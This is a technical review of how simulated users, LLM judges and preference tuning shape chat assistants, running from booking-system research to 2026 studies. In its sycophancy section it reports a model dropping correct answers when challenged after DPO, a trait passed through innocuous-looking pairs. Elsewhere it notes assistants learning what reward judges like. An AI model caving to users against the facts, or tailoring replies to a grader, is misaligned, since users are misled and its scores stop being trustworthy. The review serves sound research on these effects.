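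The mix of contexts can reverse which reply style labellers prefer. In a constructed example, an assistant is editing a cover letter. In style A, it explains each change and offers further help. In style B, it makes the change and stops. Suppose labellers prefer A in 60% of cooperative contexts and 35% of uncooperative ones.

| Cooperative contexts | Calculation | A wins overall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 35 | 57.5% |
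| 60% | 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 35 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 35 | 47.5% |

The preferred style flips when cooperative contexts fall below 60% of the data, even though every label is correct and no labeller has changed their mind.

DPO can turn these narrow majorities into large differences in behaviour. If a model ignores the context and starts out using A and B equally often, then by the formula for π*, the loss is lowest when the odds of A over B equal the odds in the labels raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the first dataset gives (57.5 / 42.5)^10, or about 21 to 1, so the model would use A 95% of the time. The evenly mixed dataset gives (47.5 / 52.5)^10, so the model would use A 27% of the time. Training normally stops well before this point, but the example shows why a ten-point difference in labels can become a larger difference in behaviour.

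### When the preference does not flip

A model that conditions well on context can vary its style to suit the context. With the same β, its best policy is to use A in about 98% of cooperative contexts and almost never in uncooperative ones. This policy is the same whether 90% or 50% of the training contexts are cooperative.

The training data needs enough pairs of both kinds. If 1% of 10,000 pairs are uncooperative, A will win about 35 of those 100, which is a clear signal. With only 20 such pairs, A would win at least half of them by chance about one time in eight, and the model could learn the wrong preference. Real contexts also differ in many ways besides cooperation, so the number of relevant examples may be much smaller than it looks.

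The model must also recognise an uncooperative user. If every dissatisfied user in training supplies an exact word count, the model may not recognise "too long." as the same kind of complaint. More simulated complaints won't help much if they are all this precise.

Some preferences stay the same whatever the mix of cooperative and uncooperative users. The overall win rate always lies between the rates for the two kinds of context, so if A wins 60% of the time with cooperative users and 55% with uncooperative ones, A wins overall under any mix. The example also assumes that labels depend on the context. In Olmo 3's self-talk pairs, the stronger model's reply wins whatever the user wanted, so the user's manner can change the preferred style only by changing how the two models reply.

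### Which replies the contexts draw out

The more sycophantic and opinionated replies that simulated users drew in PRISM-X could become the candidates in a preference pair.

If a friendly message makes both candidate responses equally flattering, the flattery has little effect on DPO, which trains on the difference between the two responses. The risk of training on the user's tone is greater when one model reacts to it more than the other. If only the more capable model answers enthusiasm with enthusiasm, Olmo 3's labelling method will reward enthusiasm, because it prefers that model's response.

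In August 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reported that something similar had happened in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions that the model could answer, then challenged each correct answer with one of 11 follow-ups, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference tuning and 32% of the time after it.

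They also retrained the model on parts of the data and tried six extra challenges that named a specific wrong answer.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Gave in to a plain challenge | Gave in when the user named a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| All the preference data | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Only strong–weak pairs | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| Only pairs selected by a GPT judge | 21.1% | 97.0% |
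| Strong–weak pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Imitating the chosen replies | 21.3% | 98.2% |

The simulated follow-ups are unlikely to have caused the increase. Olmo 3's 10,000 multi-turn conversations are separate from its 125,000 strong–weak pairs, and training on those pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the full data did. The user corrects a fact in only 11 of the multi-turn conversations, and in those both the chosen and rejected replies comply.

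The cause seems to be the models that wrote the replies. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen replies, gave in to plain challenges 13.6% of the time, while Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected replies, gave in 0.6% of the time. The researchers kept the prompts the same and trained 15 models on replies from different pairs of writers. The ratio of the two writers' sycophancy explained about three quarters of the variation in the results (R² = 0.76).

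The individual pairs look harmless. An LLM judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen replies and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the sycophancy. A developer who reads preference pairs looking for odd messages could therefore miss this kind of effect.

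The doubling does not extend to cases where the user named a wrong answer. In those cases the model gave in almost every time even before preference tuning, so the rate could hardly rise. The model trained on reversed labels also became less accurate. Its accuracy on the full question set fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to give a readable answer.

This experiment holds the contexts fixed and changes who writes the replies, whereas a test of simulated users would need to do nearly the opposite. It shows that preference tuning can pass on a trait that nobody can see in the examples. That makes a hidden effect of simulated turns more plausible, but it isn't evidence for one.

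Models trained on human data can become sycophantic too. Kirk and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the original PRISM data, in which people wrote the prompts and follow-ups and rated the replies. The tuned models became more sycophantic, more verbose and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. These traits in an assistant therefore don't show that its training data contained simulated users.

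### How the reply gets its label

A simulated message can change the label even if the candidate replies stay the same, because the labeller has to work out from the message what the user wanted. If the message is vague, such as "too long", an LLM judge may misjudge what the person who wrote it wanted.

Sometimes the simulated user effectively supplies the label. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) scores each possible tutor message as

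s = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r,

where y is a model's prediction of how likely the student is to answer the next question correctly, r is a score for teaching quality, and λ sets the balance between them. The message with the higher score becomes the chosen one, unless the scores are too close. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that one message has a predicted success rate of 0.8 and a quality score of 0.6, while another has 0.5 and 0.8. The first wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If real students would succeed only 60% of the time after the first message, its score should have been 0.60 and the label is wrong. A simulated student who learns too easily could therefore favour tutor messages that real students wouldn't understand.

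A follow-up can also serve as a label for the reply before it. *WildFeedback* (2024) used real users' reactions in WildChat to build 20,281 preference examples. This method depends on users sometimes being dissatisfied. Simulated users who give almost nothing but praise, like those in the planning experiment, would mark almost every reply as good.

### Do LLM judges favour their own model's replies?

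Using one model as both simulated user and judge is another concern, because LLM judges may prefer text from their own model or a related one. *PRISM-X* used GPT-4o for both roles. Most research on this self-preference studies replies rather than user turns, and the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge each other's replies to 194 prompts, to test whether a family's replies won more often when the judge came from the same family. Gemma's replies, for example, received 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from the other three. The same-family advantage was 6.7 percentage points overall and ranged from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. It remained when the researchers used human judgements to control for quality.

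Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading, because it mostly measures which family is better. By that method, Qwen seemed strongly biased and Yi not at all, although both had an advantage of 7.6 points.

Familiarity may partly explain self-preference. Judges found their own family's replies much easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The order of the replies was a larger problem. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judges picked a different winner when the two replies swapped places. Kirk and colleagues also found that simulated participants had a stronger position bias than people. A developer who shows each pair in only one order may therefore get more bad labels from position bias than from self-preference.

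Earlier estimates of self-preference were probably too high. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge often picks its own bad answer simply because the question is too hard for it. In cases where the judge's own reply was the worse one, they replaced it with an equally bad reply from another model. On one set of everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own worse reply 39.1% of the time, but subtracting the rate at which it favoured the replacements left only 6.8 percentage points. Only about half of the results in the experiments they repeated stayed statistically significant.

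Some models remained biased, and although a stronger judge makes fewer errors, it isn't necessarily more neutral. Gemma 2 9B still had a bias of 22.9 points. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the remaining bias grew with size, from about zero at 3 billion parameters to 11.9 points at 32 billion.

Labels that reveal the source can themselves bias a judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written replies, which removes most differences in style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Hiding the source is an easy precaution, but it can't remove a preference for familiar wording.

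None of these experiments tests whether a judge favours replies to user messages that its own model wrote. Both candidates answer the same message, so the judge's familiarity with it shouldn't give either one an advantage. That familiarity could matter indirectly if one candidate is closer to the message in wording or tone.

### Preference leakage

A bias can also pass from training data to a later test. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on replies from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then used the same three models to judge the students. Their leakage score compares two judges, measuring the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20%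 above it. The final score averages this figure over both students.

| Model that wrote the training replies | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |

The student was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in every row. The judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the first two rows, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the third, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro in the last. Some combinations showed almost no leakage. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% with a Mistral student and 1.7% with a Qwen student.

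Style seems to account for much of the effect. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' replies, but a small classifier identified the student 82.4% of the time.

In a version with DPO, GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between two replies, and the students trained on those choices. Leakage fell to 5.2%. The students therefore picked up far more of a model's style from copying its replies than from learning from its labels.

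A simulated user gives the student even less to copy, because the student normally isn't trained to predict user turns. If a model wrote only those turns, any leakage would have to come from the kinds of reply they encourage, and it would be surprising if it exceeded the 5.2% from labels. Nobody has measured this leakage. Developers often use one model for several jobs, as *TurnWise* did with GPT-4.1, and leakage from the replies could then hide any smaller effect of the user turns.

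### Subliminal learning and model collapse

Two well-known worries about synthetic data apply less directly to user turns than they first seem to.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through unrelated data. In one experiment, a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The transfer generally failed unless both had started from the same model.

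The student in that experiment learned to predict the numbers. When user turns are masked, an assistant doesn't learn to predict the simulated user's words, so it can't pick up a hidden trait from them in the same direct way. If it is fine-tuned without masking, it could, particularly if the simulated user and the assistant start from the same model. The sycophancy in Olmo 3 looks similar but probably has a different cause, because Qwen models wrote the replies and the student came from another family.

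Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety when models train repeatedly on their own output. Rare facts and styles disappear, and small errors build up. Lambert argues that this mostly happens with unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model. Mixing in human data, using several models, removing duplicates and filtering for quality largely prevent it. The leading models need synthetic data to reach their best performance.

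That argument is convincing for assistant turns, where a developer can check quality, but less so for user turns. Quality filters can remove difficult users, whom simulated data already has too few of. Using several models may not bring them back, because simulators tend to resemble each other more than they resemble people.

In a slower loop, an assistant trained on simulated users could later play the user for the next assistant, and each round could narrow the range of contexts a little further. But each new assistant would learn from replies to those contexts rather than from the user turns themselves, and most pipelines keep adding real prompts. The studies of model collapse don't show whether this narrowing would happen, or how quickly.

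### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed only whether a human or a model wrote the follow-ups in otherwise identical preference pairs. One may exist under a different name, but the closest studies all change something else. *TurnWise* compares two kinds of model-written context and has no human-written version. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* changes the simulator that an assistant trains against, so the assistant's replies change along with the user's messages.

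An experiment could separate the possible causes in stages. A developer would start with real follow-ups and have a model rewrite each one in a simulated user's style without changing the request. Keeping the original replies and labels would test the effect of wording alone. Generating new replies to the rewritten messages would add the effect of the replies, and having someone relabel them would add the effect of the labels. A final version, in which the simulator generates its own requests, would show whether its choice of requests matters more than its style.

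The experiment would need many pairs. When the sycophancy researchers trained on random subsets of the strong–weak pairs, 10,000 pairs raised the rate of giving in from 12.5% to 14.3%, while 75,000 raised it to 31.1%. Only half of Olmo 3's 10,000 multi-turn pairs end in a simulated follow-up. If simulated turns affect assistants about as strongly as sycophantic reply writers do, a test with so few pairs could easily miss the effect.

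## What dialogue-system research found about training on simulated users

About twenty years ago, researchers working on telephone booking systems trained the same system with different simulated callers, then tested each trained version with callers it hadn't been trained on. The results show how much a trained system can depend on its simulated user, though they don't replace the missing experiment on preference pairs. The systems were also simple enough for researchers to see what each one had learned.

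### Why booking systems needed simulated callers

The central part of such a system was the dialogue manager, which decided whether to ask for the destination, confirm the date or end the call. Experts usually wrote its rules by hand and tried a few versions on real callers. In the late 1990s, researchers began to use reinforcement learning instead, in which the system tried different actions and learned which earned the most reward.

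Learning this way takes a lot of conversations. The 2005 experiments described below covered only four details of a one-way flight: origin, destination, date and time. Each could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states. With 256 possible system actions, there were 20,736 state-action combinations to explore. The researchers trained each system on 100,000 simulated calls, while their collection of real calls contained 697.

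*A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) explains that recorded calls only show how people responded to strategies already tried, so more recordings would not show how they would respond to a new one. A simulated caller can respond to a new strategy, although its response may be wrong. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) recommends starting with simulation, after which the system can continue learning from real people.

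### How the simulated callers worked

Most of these callers exchanged dialogue acts instead of sentences, so developers didn't have to imitate human wording. For example, "I want to go to London" became something like provide_info(destination = London).

In 1997, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed simulating callers with a bigram model, which chose the user's act aᵤ with probability P(aᵤ | aₛ), where aₛ is the system's last act. They estimated these probabilities by counting pairs of acts in recorded calls. The model has no memory of earlier turns, so a simulated caller can say that it is flying from New York and then give New York as its destination.

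The same researchers later developed the Levin model, which allows only sensible replies. It estimates how likely callers are to give the detail the system asked for and how likely they are to volunteer others. These probabilities determine how cooperative the simulated caller is, but they don't stop it from contradicting itself. Pietquin's model reduces this problem by making the probabilities also depend on the caller's goal and a simple memory.

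*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the agenda-based simulator, which keeps a stack of what the caller still has to say. In the paper's example, the caller wants the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer. The stack starts with the requirements at the top, the questions below them and a goodbye at the bottom.

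The simulated caller takes the top two acts from the stack and asks for a bar serving beer. The system misrecognizes the request, offers a wine bar and asks about price. The simulator adds "cheap" to the stack and puts a correction above it, so the caller first repeats the request for beer and mentions the price only after the system has recognized the correction. When the system names a suitable bar and its street, the simulator deletes the questions this has answered, leaving only the request for the phone number and the goodbye.

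The number of acts the caller takes from the stack at once determines how much it says per turn, so a developer can directly set how much the caller front-loads. The goodbye at the bottom of the stack gives the caller a natural point to stop, which GPT-4o lacked when it played the user.

This simulator needs no recorded calls, because developers can set its probabilities by hand. Schatzmann and colleagues set them this way, used the simulator to train a tourist-information system, and had 40 people try the system. It recommended a suitable venue in 145 of 160 conversations (90.6%), even though its speech recogniser had a word error rate of almost 30%. Training on a crude simulated user can therefore produce a system that works for people. The trial didn't compare this system with another, so it doesn't show whether a more realistic simulator would have produced a better system.

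Later simulators used neural networks. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) describes one that reads the caller's goal and the system's turns before generating the next act. Other researchers trained the simulator and the system together, first on recorded dialogues and then by reinforcement learning. With joint training, the two may learn to exploit the task instead of holding a realistic conversation. The gap between simulators and people remained even with more realistic designs, and *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes it as the major limitation of training on simulated users.

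### Swapping the simulated caller

Until 2005, researchers usually tested a learned strategy on the same simulated caller it was trained on. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues compared this practice with testing on other simulated callers in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. They built the bigram, Levin and Pietquin callers from the same 697 recorded calls, which 97 people had made to four hand-written systems. They then trained a separate strategy with each.

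A strategy earned 25 points for each of the four flight details it obtained and another 25 for each one it confirmed, and lost a point for every system action. A strategy that obtained and confirmed all four details in ten actions would score 190.

All three strategies beat the best hand-written system, which scored 108.2, when each was tested on the simulated caller it was trained with. The bigram strategy scored 129.9 on its own caller but only 62.9 on the Pietquin caller, far below the good hand-written systems.

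The reverse swap did little harm. The Levin and Pietquin strategies still did well with the bigram caller, and all three strategies scored about the same with it. A developer who had only the bigram caller could not have seen that one strategy was much worse than the others.

The bigram strategy failed because it often confirmed a detail by repeating it without asking a question. In the recordings, people had responded to turns that contained such a confirmation, but the bigram model couldn't learn that a confirmation on its own often gets no response. The other two callers mostly stayed silent, so the system wasted many turns.

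The cross-simulator test can expose a strategy that relies on a quirk of one simulator, because the strategy's score should fall with a simulator that lacks the quirk. The test can't detect a flaw that all the simulators share. In these experiments, for example, all the learned strategies opened by asking for all four flight details at once. On average they requested more than 90% of the details still unknown, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. Real callers would probably have misunderstood or hung up, but none of the simulated callers reacted this way, so switching simulators didn't reveal the problem.

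Schatzmann and colleagues found this problem by inspecting the strategies, and they attributed the high scores partly to unrealistically cooperative simulated callers. Testing with a similar language model in place of the original could likewise miss flaws that both models share.

The researchers evaluated the 2005 strategies using 643 recorded calls rather than new tests with people. They measured how closely each call had followed a learned strategy and correlated this with the call's score. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for bigram. These results match the cross-simulator results, but all three correlations are weak. The researchers dismissed the bigram correlation as statistically insignificant using a threshold of 0.195, which would suit about 100 calls rather than 643.

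### Six simulators, then people

In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) built six simulated users for a restaurant-booking task, trained one system with each, and tested the systems with people. Three of the simulators used an agenda, and three learned the user's behaviour from recorded dialogues. To word their replies, some filled in templates, some retrieved sentences that real users had written, and some generated their own.

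Each system then held 200 conversations with each simulator. Another 100 people, recruited online, tried each system and reported whether it had solved their problem, with "partially" counting as half a success.

| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Average with the other five | Problems solved for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 97.5% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 90.0% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
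| Agenda, generated sentences | 95.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 99.0% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
| Learned, all in one network | 77.0% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

The system trained on the agenda-based simulator with retrieved sentences ranked fifth of six when tested on that simulator and first when tested with people, though its lead over the next system was negligible. Testing each system only on its own simulator would have ranked the wrong system first. Averaging results over the other simulators correctly identified the best two systems and the worst one.

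The cross-simulator scores predicted how often a system would succeed much less accurately. The two better systems trained with learned simulators succeeded only 23% to 36% of the time with the agenda-based simulators, but solved about 80% of people's problems. A low score with an unfamiliar simulator can therefore reflect that simulator's oddities as well as a weakness in the system.

Shi and colleagues write that systems usually did best with the simulator they were trained on. But for three of the six simulators, a system trained on a different one did better. Training on one simulator therefore risks overfitting to it, and how much this matters depends on which simulators are used for training and testing.

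The paper attributes the learned simulators' weakness to missing behaviour. The agenda-based simulator had an explicit rule for asking whether anything else was on offer, but the learned simulators rarely asked. Systems trained with them therefore had little practice at answering that question before real people asked it.

The researchers suggest, less convincingly, that retrieved sentences worked because their more varied language prepared the system for real users. Among the agenda-based simulators, replacing templates with retrieved sentences did raise the share of solved problems from 81.4% to 90.6%. But the agenda-based simulator that generated its own sentences had the smallest vocabulary of all six simulators, 159 words against 383 for retrieval, and the system trained with it did just as well with people as the one trained with retrieved sentences.

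The most realistic-looking simulator also didn't train the best system. Ten volunteers read simulated dialogues and gave the highest overall rating, 4.74, to the learned simulator with templates, but the system trained on it ranked fifth when tested with people. The agenda simulator with generated sentences got the second-lowest rating, 3.36, yet its system was one of the best two. Reading transcripts would therefore have been a poor way to choose among these simulators. Covering the situations that real users create seems to have mattered more than sounding like them, though a comparison of six simulators on one task doesn't show that realism is unimportant.

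### Recruited callers and real ones

Studies of simulated users often treat paid participants as the human standard. Ai, Raux and colleagues tested this practice in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (2007), using Let's Go, a telephone service that gave bus times in Pittsburgh. They recruited 39 people at a university to call the service from a quiet room with three set tasks, and compared 102 of these calls with 200 from the public.

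The recruited callers talked more and their calls had more turns. Real callers interrupted, asked for help and used the phone's keypad more often. The system completed 80.7% of the recruited callers' calls but only 67% of the real ones, even though one of the tasks set for the recruited callers needed a change of bus, which the system didn't explicitly handle. A call counted as complete if the system got enough information to look up an answer and gave it, so these figures don't measure whether the answer was useful.

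The two groups also opened with different requests. Most real callers began with a bus route number, because many already knew their bus and only wanted the time. Recruited callers often began with a place, because their tasks told them where to go. The task descriptions changed what callers asked about first, even though every caller was human. A fifth of the real callers' first turns contained only background noise, compared with 2% for recruited callers.

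The two groups provided information about equally often, and the system asked for and confirmed details at similar rates. Ai and colleagues conclude that either group's data could probably train a simulator that works with dialogue acts, but not one that has to reproduce interruptions or wording.

They interpret the longer calls as a sign that recruited callers were more patient and tried harder. If the paid participants who played customers in τ-bench were also unusually patient, comparing simulated users with them understates how much more patient simulated users are than real customers. However, the two groups of callers differed in their surroundings as well as their motives, and callers in a noisy street had other reasons to struggle.

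### Measuring whether a simulator is good enough

Researchers proposed many ways to rate a simulator without running all these experiments. Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, compared 13 of them against eight desirable properties, such as predicting how well a system will do with real users, and found that none had all eight.

Researchers often measured how many of a simulated user's acts matched the real user's next turn, and how many of the real acts the simulator had predicted. In 2005, the better simulators scored about 35% on both measures, and the bigram model scored 20%. These measures penalise a reasonable reply if the real user did not give it. Ivey and colleagues faced the same difficulty with WildChat.

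Williams suggested in 2008 that a simulator should be judged by the scores it produces. Suppose that a system has talked to N real users, with scores x₁ to x_N. F₀(x) is the share of real conversations that score below x, and F₁(x) is the share of simulated ones (ties count as half). The normalised Cramér–von Mises divergence is

D = √( 12N / (4N² − 1) ) × √( Σ ( F₀(xᵢ) − F₁(xᵢ) )² ).

It is 0 when real and simulated users produce the same distribution of scores and 1 when the two distributions don't overlap. If half of the real calls but only a fifth of the simulated ones score below 100, the difference at that point is 0.3, and the simulated users are too easy to serve.

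This is a sensible measure for testing, where an unrealistic conversation doesn't matter if the score is right. It is less useful for training, because the system changes as it learns. A simulator may produce the same scores as people when tested with the old system, then respond unrealistically when the system tries a new strategy, such as asking four questions at once.

Only two of the 13 measures assess the strategy that a system learns from a simulator. One is the correlation with recorded calls from the 2005 experiments. The other is a test of the trained system with real people. Pietquin and Hastie point out that this second measure is circular, because developers use simulators to predict the results of such tests without running them.

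### From booking systems to chat assistants

The warning about matched tests applies to any assistant trained by interacting with a simulated user. The assistant can learn to suit that user, and this will look like improvement in a test with the same simulated user. Researchers have since run cross-simulator tests on chat assistants and published the results in 2026.

The booking systems could try thousands of strategies on the simulated caller and keep whatever it rewarded, including asking question after question. A model trained with DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs never interacts with the simulator, so it can't search for the simulator's weaknesses. The model can still learn from a distorted mix of user messages, as the restaurant systems did when no user asked them for another option.

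The effects are also unlikely to be the same size for chat assistants. The 2005 systems learned about callers only from the simulator, while a chat assistant has already learned from a large amount of human writing. The simulated callers had hand-built acts and narrow goals, so a program could check whether a booking was complete. A program can't check in the same way whether a revised cover letter is short enough for a user who only wrote "too long".

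The older simulators also had little in common with the systems they trained. The bigram caller's behavior was based on counts from recorded calls, while the system learned its behavior from rewards. When a language model plays the user for an assistant from the same family, both may write in the same manner and treat the same requests as reasonable. The booking experiments did not test a simulator and a system with such similarities, so they can't show whether this makes the dependence stronger or weaker.

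## What happens to chat assistants trained against simulated users

In May 2026, Suh and colleagues applied the idea behind the 2005 caller experiments to chat assistants, then had new people try the resulting assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compares copies of one assistant that differ only in the simulated user each was trained with. In one condition, a real person writes the opening message and a simulator writes the follow-ups, which is how developers build much of their multi-turn data.

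### One assistant, four simulated users

The assistant is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. All four simulators start from a larger relative, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Simulator | Opening message | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | Role-play model | Role-play model |
| Role-play, real openings | WildChat user | Role-play model |
| Role-play, personas | WildChat user | Role-play model with a random persona |
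| WildChat simulator | WildChat user | Model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages |

The role-play versions are reasonable attempts at imitating users. Even the plain prompt specifies vague early requests, occasional mistakes and little effort. One persona skips pleasantries and tells the assistant to "just guess", another makes a typo in about one word in five, and another asks things the assistant can't know, such as what a colleague would think. The WildChat simulator was trained on 268,636 conversations.

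As with UserLM-8b, the simulator receives a short statement of a real WildChat user's intent, but the assistant doesn't. The conversation runs until the simulator ends it or has sent five messages, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. Two LLM judges then read the conversation and the intent and score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of their scores.

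The training algorithm, GRPO, has the assistant hold five conversations from the same starting point and compares their rewards. If the scores are 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, the average is 7.4, so the replies in the conversation that scored 9 become more likely because it is 1.6 above average, and those in the conversation that scored 6 become less likely. The usual formula also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation. A full training run takes about 100,000 simulated conversations and three days on eight processors.

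### What the follow-ups contributed

Suh and colleagues first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult real conversations from WildChat that they had kept out of training. Each assistant writes the next reply in a conversation. Three LLM judges, none of them used in training, check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation. When two assistants are compared, the one that meets more requirements wins, and a tie counts as half a win.

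| Simulator in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant | Losses to the WildChat simulator's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | 68.4% |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 63.9% |
| Role-play, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| Role-play, personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | 58.5% |
| WildChat simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | – |

The third row matters most for preference data. The assistant trained with role-play follow-ups beat the untrained assistant in 59.9% of comparisons, but lost 60.0% of its comparisons with the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator's follow-ups. Both conditions used real openings, so the difference comes from what the simulated user did after the first reply. Compared with the untrained assistant, role-play follow-ups raised the share of requirements met by 5.5 points, and the WildChat simulator's raised it by 10.4.

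Part of that difference may come from when the simulated users stopped rather than what they wrote. The role-play simulators almost never ended a conversation, while the WildChat simulator usually stopped where the real person had. An assistant trained with the role-play simulators therefore spends many turns on conversations that a real user would already have left.

The test also favored the WildChat simulator, because WildBench's conversations come from users of the same chatbot. The margins of error, about 2.7 points on each win rate, account for the choice of test conversations but not for random variation between training runs. However, the researchers repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and got the same ranking. In that experiment, the assistant trained with real openings and role-play follow-ups lost to the one trained with the WildChat simulator 59.3% of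 the time.

### What 283 people preferred

For the human study, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Participants chose a subject from a list and answered a few questions about it before starting, so that they would have something definite in mind. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At each turn, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked one and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

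| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| WildChat simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| WildChat simulator against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with plain role-play raised the assistant's reward considerably but made no detectable difference to people. The WildChat simulator produced a real but modest gain, as people still preferred the other assistant in about four out of ten comparisons.

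Participants often described the WildChat simulator's assistant as personal and aware of context, though some found its responses too long or too literary when they wanted something short. They liked the plain role-play assistant for its complete drafts and tidy structure, but often called it stiff and heavy on bullet points. The untrained assistant was direct, and some participants noticed it losing track of earlier details.

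The study left out the assistant that practised with real openings and role-play follow-ups, so the 57.3% result combines the effects of the openings and the follow-ups. On WildBench, the same two assistants differed by 7.9 points, of which 3.0 came from switching to real openings and 4.9 from switching to the WildChat simulator's follow-ups. The split may well be similar for people, but nobody has tested it.

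### Testing each assistant with other simulated users

The researchers also ran a cross-simulator test, the same check that had revealed the weak booking strategies. They added a second WildChat simulator, which was trained on later conversations (mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini) and was not used to train the assistants. The table gives the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Plain role-play | Real openings | Personas | WildChat simulator |
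|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second WildChat simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Each column is an assistant, named after the simulator it was trained with. Scores are comparable only within a row, because cooperative simulated users tend to produce higher scores for every assistant.

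The assistant trained with real openings and role-play follow-ups is 0.7 points behind the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator when both talk to the role-play simulator that the first one trained with. The gap is 4.3 points with the WildChat simulator and 8.1 with the second simulator. A developer who tested only with the role-play simulator would conclude that the two assistants were nearly equal.

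The assistant trained against the WildChat simulator scored highest in every row, including those for the role-play simulators it wasn't trained against. Training with realistic users didn't make it worse at serving cooperative ones, at least by the judges' scores.

As with the restaurant systems, the cross-simulator test was better at ranking the assistants than at predicting how much people would like them. With the WildChat simulator, the plain role-play assistant scored 12 points above the untrained one, yet people had no preference between them. This is probably because the scores come from the same two judges that supplied the reward in training. The assistant may have learned to write the thorough, well-structured replies that LLM judges tend to like, whoever the user is.

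### Why the gap grows in later turns

Suh and colleagues also compared conversations of different lengths. When the WildChat simulator played the user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, but the score of the one trained on role-play follow-ups fell faster. When a role-play simulator played the user, the scores and the gap between the assistants stayed roughly the same regardless of length.

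The proposed explanation is that errors compound. Suppose a simulated user asks for a cover letter and then writes "too long". An assistant that has only practised with clear requests may cut the wrong paragraph. The user's next message then refers to the bad cut, perhaps without naming it, so the conversation becomes even less like the ones the assistant practised, and another mistake becomes more likely. A cooperative user keeps the errors from compounding by saying exactly what went wrong and how to fix it.

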